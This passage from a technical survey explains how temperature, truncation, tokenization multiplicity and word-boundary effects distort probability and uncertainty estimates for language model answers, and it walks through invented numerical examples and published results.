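They shuffled the answer options before every draw, which partly hides the loss because the ten draws did not come from one distribution. A model that always picks the same option for a given order, but different options for different orders, would get a positive entropy even if truncation had removed all the randomness from each draw. Their entropy therefore reflects both the spread of the truncated distribution and the model's sensitivity to the order of the options.

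Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) say in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that nobody has yet systematically studied how the estimation method affects entropy estimates, or how the sampling that produces a text relates to the sampling that measures its uncertainty. Two studies do include small tests of the settings.

### Do the settings change the results?

Testoni and Calixto repeated their experiment at a temperature of 1.0. The ranking of the models by accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates barely changed. Only DeepSeek-R1-70B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, became less accurate and less well calibrated. At the higher temperature it had the best AUROC of the ten models, .898, but the worst *expected calibration error*, .119, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

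Testoni and Calixto leave the cause of this decline open and say that finding it would need more temperatures and a separate set of questions. Long reasoning gives a stray token more chances to spoil the answer, but length alone does not seem to explain the decline, because the other reasoning model in the study, s1.1-32B, showed none.

Both runs used nucleus truncation at $p=0.9$, so comparing them can't show what truncation does. In the invented case, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 without truncation would raise the entropy from 0.08 to 0.36. With truncation at $p=0.9$, the entropy is zero at both temperatures, so an experimenter would see no change. A finding of "little change" could therefore mean either that the estimates are robust or that truncation removed whatever the higher temperature would have revealed.

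Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) varied the truncation in *Decoding Uncertainty*. Their main experiments compare nine deterministic ways of generating text, including *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. An appendix adds random sampling at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$. They measured uncertainty by the negative log-probability of the generated text and by the average entropy of its next-token distributions.

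Hashimoto and colleagues judged each uncertainty score by simulating the removal of outputs, most uncertain first, and tracking the average quality of those that remained. The *prediction–rejection ratio* compares this result with that of removing the worst outputs first, which would score 100. With log-probability as the uncertainty score, the average ratio was 31.2 for greedy decoding, 30.8 for temperature sampling and 31.0 for nucleus sampling. With token entropy, the ratios were 22.7, 22.5 and 23.2. They conclude that random sampling does little to improve reliability.

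The result is narrow because it comes from one seven-billion-parameter model, Llama2-7B-Chat, on trivia, translation and programming. The study also did not test semantic entropy, which describes the spread of answers across many generated texts. Each score it tested describes the probabilities along a single text. Like AUROC, the ratio depends on the order of the uncertainty scores, so it can't detect entropies that are uniformly too small.

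The study's main results show that a ranking measure can miss a large change in entropy. DoLa, one of the nine methods, adjusts each prediction by contrasting the model's final layer with an earlier one. On trivia questions, it cut the average token entropy of Llama2-7B-Chat by more than half, from 0.13 to 0.05, but the prediction–rejection ratio for that entropy barely changed: it was 49.2 with DoLa and 49.1 with greedy decoding.

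These tests are somewhat reassuring for a developer who only wants to send the most doubtful answers to a human reviewer, but they are very little help in determining whether an answer has a probability of .91 or 1. Testing that would require sampling many answers to each question from both the raw and the truncated distribution of the same model, then directly comparing the entropies and the calibration.

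### Raw and processed numbers

A text can be generated from one distribution and scored with another. This is clearest in greedy decoding, which leaves only one possible token at each step, so the distribution it effectively samples from always has zero entropy. The average token entropy of 0.13 in the greedy run must therefore come from the distribution before the token is chosen. A researcher can likewise generate text with truncation and still score it with the raw distribution, if the software returns the raw values.

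Software can report numbers from before or after it applies temperature and truncation. Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used open library, can return the model's unprocessed output as `logits` and the processed values as `scores`. vLLM, the software that Testoni and Calixto used to run their models, has a setting that selects raw or processed values. In the invented case with truncation at $p=0.9$, the raw log-probability of the leading answer is −0.09 and the processed one is 0. Both are correct, but they measure different things, and readers can't tell which one a paper means if it reports only "the log-probability".

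Anyone with access to a model can test whether its reported probabilities are raw or processed. They can request the first token of an answer to the same prompt at two different temperatures and compare the probabilities. Raw values stay the same apart from small numerical noise, while processed values change. Checking whether the listed probabilities add up to one is less reliable, because a short list of either kind can add up to less than one.

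Sometimes the returned numbers are not log-probabilities. Hashimoto and colleagues report an average negative log-probability of 8.4 for greedy decoding on trivia questions, but −1,721 for SLED, a method that rewrites the logits during generation. A probability can't exceed one, so its negative logarithm can't be below zero, as the SLED figure is. The figure for diverse beam search is 1,752. This method develops several candidate texts at once and subtracts a penalty from a candidate's score when it resembles the others, so the total may include these penalties. Such scores may still partly rank outputs, but they are not a sound basis for a confidence estimate.

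Many commercial services return probabilities for only a few of the most probable tokens at each step, and some return none. GPT-4 returned none when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they counted how often each meaning appeared among the sampled answers. On the models where they could compare the two methods, counting worked about as well as using the probabilities. But counting only includes answers that were sampled, so if the service also truncates the distribution, the user cannot tell what is missing.

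### What a partial list still reveals

Truncation preserves the odds between surviving tokens, so the first two answers in the invented case still have odds of about 15 to 1 after nucleus truncation at $p=0.95$. Temperature changes the odds, but we can reverse the change. At a temperature of 0.6 they are about 93 to 1, and raising 93 to the power of 0.6 gives about 15 again.

A zero carries no such information. The third answer had a raw probability of .03, but its processed probability would also be zero if the raw one had been .003 or close to zero. We need at least one raw probability to recover anything about the removed tokens. The raw probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so the total for any tokens missing from a list is one minus the sum of the listed raw probabilities.

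This alone corrects the false certainty in the invented case. Suppose the software saved only the leading answer's raw probability, .91. The other tokens then share .09. The entropy is at least 0.30 nats, its value if a single token has all of the .09, so we can rule out zero. For a vocabulary of 50,000, it is at most 1.28 nats, its value if the .09 is spread evenly over the other tokens. If the software also saved the .06, the range narrows to between 0.36 and 0.68 nats.

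The same reasoning puts bounds on the probability of an answer. Imagine a yes-or-no question for which a service returns five raw probabilities for the first token, and assume for simplicity that this token settles the answer:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | .55 |
| "No" | .20 |
| "yes" | .12 |
| "no" | .05 |
| "Maybe" | .03 |

The probabilities of the listed tokens sum to .95, so .05 is missing. The two listed forms of "yes" total .67. The probability of a "yes" answer must therefore lie between .67, if none of the missing probability belongs to other ways of saying yes, and .72, if all of it does.

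We can also bound the credence under the definition Hofweber and colleagues settled on, which divides the probability of assent by the total for assent and dissent. If all the missing probability belongs to "no", the credence is .67/.97, or .69. If it all belongs to "yes", the credence is .72/.97, or .74. This range is narrow enough for most purposes, although the list covers only five tokens out of tens of thousands.

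The bounds are valid only if the probabilities are raw. If the service had truncated the distribution to these five tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, the missing probability would appear to be zero, and the calculation would return a single, unjustifiably precise value of .71.

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for longer answers, because truncation drops probability at every step. Herbold and Lemmerich note that with a top-k list we don't know in advance how much probability the estimate will cover, whereas a nucleus list guarantees a minimum. But that guarantee applies to only one step at a time. If we follow only tokens inside a nucleus of $p=0.9$ and answers have up to five tokens, the answers we can reach hold at least 0.9⁵, or 0.59, of the total probability. For answers of up to 20 tokens, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.12. The actual coverage may be much higher,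 but we have to track the dropped probability to find out.

### Bounds for whole answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's complete response has some property, such as containing no private email address. The property can be anything a deterministic program can check by reading the response. If the program checks whether a response names Paris as the capital, the bounds apply to the probability of that answer across all its wordings.

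The algorithm starts with bounds of 0 and 1 and a list of unresolved sequences that contains only the empty response. At each step it takes the most probable sequence off the list. If the sequence is incomplete, the algorithm runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds the extended sequences to the list. If the sequence is complete, the program checks whether it has the property. The algorithm adds the sequence's probability to the lower bound if it does and subtracts it from the upper bound if it doesn't. The gap between the bounds is always the total probability of the unresolved sequences.

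On the running example, the checks would go like this:

| Response checked | Names Paris? | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 1 |
| "Paris" (.40) | Yes | .40 | 1 |
| "It's Paris" (.25) | Yes | .65 | 1 |
| "Lyon" (.20) | No | .65 | .80 |
| "The capital is Paris" (.15) | Yes | .80 | .80 |

We can stop at any row and still have valid bounds. For example, after three checks, the probability of Paris must lie between .65 and .80.

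Following every token in a large vocabulary would take too much computation, so Wadhwa and colleagues truncate as well. At each step they keep at most 500 tokens and at most the top 99% of the probability. They add the discarded probability to the upper bound, because every discarded response might have the property, and they don't rescale what is left as an ordinary sampler would. The bounds therefore remain valid for the raw distribution. In their tests the discarded probability averaged between .0015 and .024 per prompt, depending on the task.

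The BEAVER paper also proves that taking the most probable sequence first requires the fewest model runs. A sequence can't become more probable as it grows, so any method that resolves every sequence above a given probability must run the model on every incomplete sequence above that probability. BEAVER runs the model on only those sequences.

The tightness of the bounds depends heavily on how long and varied the responses are. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. When the models had up to 16 tokens to complete an email address, BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 model runs per prompt, and the average gap between the bounds was at most .043. In a toxicity test with responses of up to 32 tokens, the average lower and upper bounds on Gemma-3-12B's probability of giving a non-toxic response were .031 and .317.

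Extra computation narrows the gap slowly. On a code-completion task with Qwen3-4B, resolving every sequence with a probability above .01 took about 220 runs per prompt and left an average gap of .39. Lowering the threshold to .0001 took about 6,100 runs and left a gap of .15.

A simpler method is to draw responses at random and, as before, count the raw probability of each distinct response once. This also gives valid bounds, and it makes the recorded probabilities of ordinary samples more informative than frequencies. It was much less efficient in the tests. For Gemma-3-12B on the toxicity task, random drawing left average bounds of .020 and .954 after more than three times as many runs of the model. Part of BEAVER's advantage there is probably that a response counts as toxic as soon as any opening stretch of it does, so BEAVER can reject every response with that opening at once. On the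 email task, which has no such shortcut, the two methods classified nearly the same prompts as risky, but random drawing needed about 13 times as many runs.

Wadhwa and colleagues say that BEAVER does not apply to models behind a commercial interface, because it needs the model's next-token distributions. But its bounds could also be computed from partial lists of next-token probabilities, if a service returned raw probabilities and let the user ask for the next token after any chosen opening. The missing probability would count toward the upper bound at each step, so shorter lists would give wider bounds.

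Paraphrase is a harder problem. Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled the written reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on toxic prompts, then computed bounds for the answer that followed. The reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 301 cases, but BEAVER could certify in only one of them that the answer had at least a .9 probability of being non-toxic. The model could word its refusal in so many ways that nearly every wording had a probability below the .001 limit for individual sequences, which left most of the probability unresolved.

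## Does it matter that one string can be split into tokens in many ways?

A researcher who wants the probability of an answer usually runs the tokenizer on it and multiplies the probabilities of the resulting tokens. This counts only the canonical sequence and omits every other way of splitting the same text. The omitted share of the probability can be large for rare words, odd formatting and some languages.

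### How byte-pair encoding picks one sequence

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with *byte-pair encoding* (BPE). BPE starts from single characters (strictly, the bytes that encode them) and counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a large body of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that merge to a list, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

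Suppose the text consists of "cab" five times, "ca" four times and "ab" three times. The pair c, a occurs nine times and the pair a, b eight times, so the first merge creates the token "ca". Each "cab" is now "ca" followed by "b", so the pair ca, b occurs five times and the pair a, b only three. The second merge therefore creates "cab" and the third creates "ab". The resulting vocabulary is a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, which *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses as an example.

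To tokenize a new text, BPE splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For the word "cab", it merges c|a|b into ca|b and then into the single token cab, which is the word's canonical tokenization. But the smaller tokens stay in the vocabulary, so ca|b, c|ab and c|a|b also spell the word. These sequences never appear in training as spellings of "cab", but softmax gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so each sequence has a nonzero probability too.

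The canonical sequence isn't always the shortest. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thinging" into T|hing|ing, although Th|inging would take only two tokens. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary, and that the paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷.

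### What the canonical score leaves out

The marginal string probability adds up all the alternatives:

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} P(t \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(s)$ is the set of all token sequences that spell the string $s$, and $P(t \mid x)$ is the chain-rule probability of one such sequence $t$ given the context $x$. The canonical score is one term of this sum, so it can't exceed the string's total probability and may underestimate it.

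The running example assumed that each answer had one tokenization. Suppose instead that the .20 for "Lyon" consists of .17 for the canonical single token and .03 for the non-canonical sequence Ly|on. The canonical scores of the four answers are then .40, .25, .15 and .17, which add up to .97. The missing .03 is the probability of the non-canonical sequence. If a model can produce non-canonical sequences, its canonical scores over all possible strings add up to less than one. We can estimate the shortfall by sampling texts from the model, retokenizing each one, and counting how often the tokens differ from those the model produced.

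### Estimating the full sum

Geh and colleagues prove that computing the marginal exactly is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems, such as counting how many settings of a row of on–off switches satisfy a list of conditions. The proof encodes the switches as text. In the version for a related problem, finding the most likely tokenization, each switch is a copy of "abc", which can be split into tokens as a|bc for "on" or ab|c for "off". The rest of the text is more probable if the switch settings satisfy the conditions. Adding up the probabilities of all tokenizations then amounts to counting the settings that work, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models and texts, so it is still possible to add up the probabilities of the 52 tokenizations of "Tokens".

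For longer texts, researchers estimate the sum by *importance sampling*:

$$P(s \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{P(t_k \mid x)}{Q(t_k \mid s)}$$

They draw $K$ tokenizations $t_1,\dots,t_K$ from a *proposal distribution* $Q$, which produces only sequences that spell $s$. Dividing by $Q$ corrects for some sequences being drawn more often than others. Geh and colleagues build $Q$ from the model by removing, at each step, every token that doesn't fit the remaining text and rescaling the others, much as truncation does.

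An invented case shows how this works and where it goes wrong:

| Sequence | Model's probability | Proposal probability | Value of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| cab | .300 | .980 | 0.31 |
| ca\|b | .012 | .010 | 1.20 |
| c\|ab | .006 | .006 | 1.00 |
| c\|a\|b | .002 | .004 | 0.50 |

On average, the estimate equals the true marginal of .32. But 82% of the time, all ten draws are the canonical sequence, and the estimate is .31, slightly too low. When a rare draw produces another sequence, the estimate is far too high.

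*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in practice. Its alternative to importance sampling starts with every sequence made by splitting one token of the canonical sequence in two. It then adds distinct random sequences up to a maximum length and sums the model's probabilities for all of them. Because no sequence is counted twice, the total is a guaranteed lower bound. With the same number of samples, importance sampling's estimate of the non-canonical part of the probability fell below this bound for 52% to 83% of the answers and translations scored, depending on the model and task.

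Published gaps estimated by importance sampling may therefore be somewhat too small. The error seems unlikely to be large for short texts, because Chirkova and colleagues and Geh and colleagues both checked their estimates against exact sums on such texts and found them close.

### How large is the gap?

Cao and Rimell (2021) made the first measurements in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, using models they had trained on English and German news. They compared *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probability per word, so lower is better. Marginalizing barely changed perplexity on news like the training text, but lowered it by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers and 0.9% on German web pages.

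Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, on a wider range of texts. In most cases the gap was no more than 0.5% of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the text's probability. A small gap in the logarithm can be a much larger gap in the probability. For a text with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a 0.5% gap in the logarithm makes the marginal about three times the canonical score. The last column below shows this factor for 100 characters of text, calculated from their average gaps.

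| Text | Model | Gap in log-likelihood | Marginal ÷ canonical, per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% | 1.06 |
| English Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% | 1.4 |
| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.98% | 1.5 |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 1.00% | 1.8 |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% | 3.1 |
| Speech transcripts | GPT-2 | 1.99% | 4.1 |
| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.56% | 8.4 |

At the rate for English Wikipedia, the canonical score of a ten-character answer would be about 3% too low. The gap depends on both the text and the model. On the same speech transcripts, BLOOM's gap was only 0.23%.

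Geh and colleagues also found that the canonical tokenization accounted for nearly all of a string's marginal probability in most cases, but including the other tokenizations usually improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When they ranked the options by a sampled estimate of the marginal instead of the canonical probability, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 60.4% on HellaSwag, from 44.1% to 45.4% on SocialIQA and from 30.8% to 33.1% on OpenBookQA. Gemma gained between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. Mamba, a small model with a different architecture, gained 5.7 points on OpenBookQA and lost 0.8 on HellaSwag.

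These gains don't show that canonical scores misstate the probability of an answer. Geh and colleagues chose the number of samples that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, and the advantage appeared before the estimates had converged. With enough samples, the estimates approach the canonical scores, so the advantage should mostly disappear. Before then, the estimates give extra weight to unusual tokenizations, which apparently contain some independent information about which answer is right.

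Pohl and colleagues found less benefit when they ranked the options by the non-canonical sequences alone. On science questions, their lattice method scored 81.1% with the largest Gemma 3 model they tested, compared with 93.4% for canonical scores. That is far better than guessing, so the non-canonical sequences contain information, but canonical scoring was more accurate in nearly every test. The main exception was Llama 2 on medical questions, where the larger version's score rose from 36.6% to 40.7% with importance sampling. They also report that most of the probability in these models is on the canonical sequence, and that much of the rest is on sequences only one split away from it.

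### How often do recent models leave the canonical sequence?

Counting non-canonical outputs avoids importance sampling. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, generated about 2,000 outputs for each of twelve combinations of model and task. The tasks were all arithmetic or school mathematics. For two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, at most 0.39% of outputs were non-canonical. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rate reached 5.2%. Even then, the tokens involved never exceeded 0.08% of the total. In about three quarters of the affected places, the model had produced separate tokens that the tokenizer would have merged.

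The rates are much higher in German. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, asked models to translate, correct and rephrase short texts and to solve mathematics problems. Between 5% and 29% of the German outputs were non-canonical, with the highest rate for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. At a rate of 29%, the probabilities of the canonical tokenizations of all possible outputs would add up to only about .71.

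Commercial services often hide the tokens but bill by token count, so Chatzi and colleagues looked for identical texts with different counts. They found such texts in the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well as open ones. For one OpenAI model, at least 7% of prompts in Turkish and in Swahili produced such a pair.

Chatzi and colleagues prove that for BPE and two other common kinds of tokenizer, once a sequence becomes non-canonical, adding tokens can't make it canonical again. Longer outputs are therefore more likely to be non-canonical. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the sequence non-canonical, about 1% of 100-token outputs would be non-canonical, and about 10% of 1,000-token outputs. Non-canonical splits also tend to repeat. In longer German translations, when a model split a word non-canonically the first time and the word came up again, it used the same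 split every time in 88% of cases.

A single odd split in the middle of a long solution makes the whole sequence non-canonical, but the solution can still end in the same number. A high rate of non-canonical outputs therefore doesn't mean that the probability of the final answer is off by the same amount.

### Forcing the model to stay canonical

Instead of adding up the alternatives, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, remove them. They regard the probability of non-canonical sequences as an error, since the tokenizer could never have put one in the training data. Their global method conditions the model on producing a canonical sequence:

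$$g(t \mid x) = \frac{P(t \mid x)}{Z} \ \text{ if } t \text{ is canonical, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability of all canonical sequences, which is .97 in the modified running example. Exact sampling from $g$ can be slow, so they also propose a local method. At each step, it gives zero probability to any token that would break canonicality and rescales the probabilities of the others.

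The two methods correspond to the global and local normalization of truncated sampling. In the table below, the local method allows "Ly" because it could begin a name such as "Lyle". But the method then forbids "on" and must continue with another token, however unlikely.

| String | Marginal | Canonical score | Global method | Local method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | .40 | .40 | .41 | .40 |
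| "It's Paris" | .25 | .25 | .26 | .25 |
| "The capital is Paris" | .15 | .15 | .15 | .15 |
| "Lyon" | .20 | .17 | .18 | .17 |
| Other strings beginning "Ly" | 0 | 0 | 0 | .03 |
| Total | 1 | .97 | 1 | 1 |

Vieira and colleagues prove that both methods bring the model closer to the true distribution of *token sequences*. They tested this by measuring the average number of bits the model needed to encode a held-out text. On news text, the global method reduced the figure for Llama 3.1 8B from 161.5 to 160.1 bits, while the local method left it unchanged to one decimal place. On Wikipedia text, the local method reduced it from 248.2 to 245.8 bits, and the global method reduced it to 246.8. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with the constraint built in helped very slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning.

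By their theorem, the global saving equals $-\log_2 Z$, so a saving of 1.4 bits implies that $Z$ was about .38. Roughly three fifths of the texts that Llama 3.1 8B would write without a prompt therefore contain a non-canonical stretch. Dong and Qin's rate for the same model family was under 0.4%, which shows how much the rate depends on the task. Unprompted text can be long and can switch into any language or format.

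Chatzi and colleagues, who developed the local method independently, point out that the guarantee doesn't extend to strings. If the model's probability of .20 for "Lyon" was correct, deleting Ly|on makes the distribution over strings worse. In their German tests, the local method's quality scores, on scales from 0 to 1, were the same or up to .02 lower, and the differences were within the margins of error.

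Canonicalization gives the probabilities of a modified model, whereas marginalization gives the probability that the existing model will write the string. If the canonical score understates "Lyon" relative to "Paris", the global method does too.

### Non-canonical input

A model may also have to read an unusual tokenization, because someone supplied it or because the model has just produced it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the input at random into smaller tokens on 20 benchmarks. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. When every character was its own token, Qwen kept 90.8%. Some alternative splits improved performance. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

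Base models did far worse. Given an instruction split into characters, they often produced misspelled text such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both base and post-trained models treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes, but that base models continue the misspelling while post-trained models answer in normal spelling.

The robustness is also weaker outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. Random splits reduced performance by about 24% on average for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. The losses were larger in languages where the tokenizer already breaks words into many pieces.

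These results suggest that one odd split early in an answer will rarely ruin a post-trained model's answer in English. But the model's probabilities can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Cao and Rimell found that their model gave a repeated word a much lower probability when it was tokenized differently from its earlier appearance than when it was tokenized the same way. Saving a model's answer as text and tokenizing it again before scoring can therefore give the probability of a token sequence the model never produced. Saving the original tokens avoids this.

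### Which answers need the correction?

The missing probability comes mostly from a small share of words. When Chirkova and colleagues split Wikipedia text roughly into words, their sampling method gave the canonical tokenization a probability above .999 for 90% of them, including "larger" and "amphibians". It fell below .5 for only 0.7%, among them "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine". An answer like "Paris" is therefore very unlikely to need the correction, but the name of an extinct amphibian might.

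In extreme cases, the canonical score can be far below a string's total probability. Gemma's tokenizer splits "tongueless" into tong|uel|ess, which has 47% of the string's probability, while the more natural tongue|less has 52%. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that one alternative had 99.5% of the probability and the canonical sequence had just 0.04%, so the canonical score would be too low by a factor of 2,500. Formatting can have a similar effect. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2 put only 2.7% of the probability on the canonical sequence for a short Wikipedia passage with unusual line breaks and spacing. Prompts that end in a space or partway through a word can also lead a model away from the canonical tokenization.

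A developer can check a short answer with little compute by scoring every sequence that splits one canonical token in two and adding their probabilities to that of the canonical sequence. The total is still a lower bound, and it can miss a more probable sequence that merges tokens or moves a boundary, as tongue|less and the favored tokenization of "Hypnopaturist" both do. For a single rare word, the developer can often list all the tokenizations instead.

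Estimates made by counting sampled answers as text need no correction, because the count for "Lyon" already includes answers the model generated as Ly|on. The problem arises only when someone calculates the probability of a chosen string. For short answers in common English words, the error is a few percent or less, much smaller than the effect of paraphrase, which was a factor of two in the running example.

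## How do spaces and word boundaries shift the probabilities of words and answers?

Adding up the probabilities of all the tokenizations of a text gives the probability of the complete text. But researchers often want the probability of one word in the middle of a text, or of an answer that follows a fixed prompt, and then it matters where tokens begin and end. In most tokenizers, the space before a word belongs to the word's first token, so " mark" is a single token. After a model produces " mark", the word may still continue, because the next token could be "er".

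### Words inside longer words

A word's probability is usually computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. When a word's first token includes the space before it, this gives the probability of the word *or any longer word that starts with the same tokens*. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove that the resulting word probabilities can add up to more than one. They consider a model that is certain to produce " mat" and then "ron". Multiplying the token probabilities gives both "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1, for a total of 2, even though only "matron" can occur.

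The error can also rank words incorrectly. After "I was a", "matron" is more plausible than "mat". But GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the product of the token probabilities for "matron" can never be higher than the product for "mat". In "I was a mat in France", the implausibility of "mat" instead lowers the probability of the next word, "in", because "ron" takes some of the probability after " mat".

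Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correct formula:

$$P(w \mid c) = P(t_w \mid c) \cdot \frac{\sum_{s \in B} p(s \mid c, t_w)}{\sum_{s \in B} p(s \mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $t_w$ is the token sequence for the word $w$, and $B$ is the set of tokens that start a new word, plus the end marker. The numerator is the probability that the word ends after $t_w$. The denominator is the probability that the last word of the context had ended. If the context is "She saw the", the model still assigns some probability to "She saw them", which we have ruled out by fixing the third word as "the".

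Suppose that after "She saw the", a model gives " mark" a probability of .30 and all tokens that start a new word a total of .96. After " mark", a new word starts with probability .70, "er" follows with probability .25, and other endings share .05. After "marker", a new word starts with probability .96. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Word | Product of its tokens | Probability that the word ends there | Corrected probability |
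|---|---|---|---|
| mark | .30 | .70 | .30 × .70 / .96 = .22 |
| marker | .30 × .25 = .075 | .96 | .075 × .96 / .96 = .075 |

The uncorrected figure for "mark" is more than a third too high, because it includes all the probability of "marker", which is counted again on its own row.

The correction takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these next-token probabilities anyway. The set $B$ depends on what counts as a word. If a comma ends a word, tokens that start with punctuation belong in $B$ too. A few tokenizers attach the space to the end of a word rather than the start, and for them the plain product is usually right.

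Over a whole text, the corrections nearly cancel, because the numerator of each word's correction is the denominator of the next word's. But they matter to people who study single words, such as psycholinguists, who use the negative logarithm of a word's probability to predict how long people take to read it. Oh and Schuler found that the correction made these predictions fit ordinary reading times slightly worse, while Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on some of the same data. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the two teams used different statistical models. Pimentel and Meister report that the correction did not change the conclusions of the earlier studies they repeated.

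The correction can change which answer appears more probable. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Nigeria" into "Niger" and "ia", and a model gives "Niger" a probability of .50 and then "ia" a probability of .90. Multiplying the token probabilities gives .50 for "Niger" and .45 for "Nigeria", so "Niger" seems more probable. If the answer ends after "Niger" with probability .10 and always ends after "Nigeria", the true probabilities are .05 and .45. When the answer is the whole reply, we can fix this by including the end marker in the product, as in the "Charles Darwin" example. When the model would go on writing, we need the word correction.

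### Prompts that end inside a token

A related problem is that the tokenizer always places a token boundary at the end of a prompt, even where it would not have placed one in the full text. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, isolate this problem using a source that generates strings of A and B, with the vocabulary {AA, A, B}. The tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits, so it splits AABAAAB into AA|B|AA|A|B.

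Suppose that in this source an A is followed by another A with probability .6 and by a B with probability .4. The tokenizer merges two adjacent As whenever the first is at the start of a token, so a lone A token appears in the training data only when the next letter is B. If a user types "A", a perfectly trained model therefore gives B a probability of 1 and A a probability of 0 as the next letter, although another A follows 60% of the time in the source.

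More training can't fix this, because the model's token probabilities are correct. The *token* A carries more information than the *letter* A, since it implies that the next letter wasn't another A.

To correct the error, we go back to before the ambiguous letter and consider every token that could have produced it. If half of all texts start with A, the first token has these probabilities:

| First token | Probability | Starts with "A"? | Starts with "AA"? |
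|---|---|---|---|
| AA | .5 × .6 = .30 | Yes | Yes |
| A | .5 × .4 = .20 | Yes | No |
| B | .50 | No | No |

Texts that start with "A" have a total probability of .50, and those that start with "AA" have .30. The probability that a second A follows the first is .30/.50, or .6, which matches the source.

For longer prompts, Phan and colleagues go back to the last token that isn't part of any longer token, such as B or AA here, since later text can't change the tokenization up to that point. They then compute the probability of the leftover text in steps. If the leftover is "bee", they add up the probabilities of all tokens that start with "bee", such as "beer". The tokenizer could also take a shorter token first, say "b", so they multiply the probability of "b" by the probability of "ee" after it, which they compute in the same way.

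They tested the method on a small transformer trained on an artificial source in which each letter depended on the previous three. The model's next-token probabilities, read directly, were badly wrong, including some near zero for letters that the source often produced. The corrected probabilities matched the source's.

Large models show the same effect. When Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model assigned " one" a probability of .98. When they added a space to the end, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the most likely continuation began with "ills". In the training data, the space before "one" is nearly always part of the token " one", so a separate space is strong evidence that other text comes next.

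*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a longer prompt makes the expected text less likely. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gives " world" a probability of .03 after "Hello", but gives "ld" a probability of only .0005 after "Hello wor".

English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by never ending a prompt with a space or in the middle of a word. That doesn't work in Chinese, which is written without spaces. One token can cover several Chinese words, so a prompt that ends with a complete word may still end inside a token. Programmers also run into the problem when they ask for a completion halfway through a variable name.

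### From tokens to characters

The two-letter correction works for any text if we can list every token sequence that might have produced the prompt. Vieira and colleagues call this list the prompt's *covering*. It contains each sequence that spells the prompt, with a last token that may run past the end of it. In the two-letter example, the covering of "A" is AA and A. The probability that a text starts with the string $s$ is the sum over its covering $C(s)$, and the probability of the next character $x$ is a ratio of two such sums:

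$$P(s\ldots) = \sum_{t \in C(s)} P(t), \qquad P(x \mid s) = \frac{P(sx\ldots)}{P(s\ldots)}$$

The dots mean that any text may follow, and $P(t)$ is the product of the token probabilities in $t$. The same ratio gives the probability of any string of characters, so it can also replace the word correction if we compute the probability of "mark" followed by a space or another character that ends a word.

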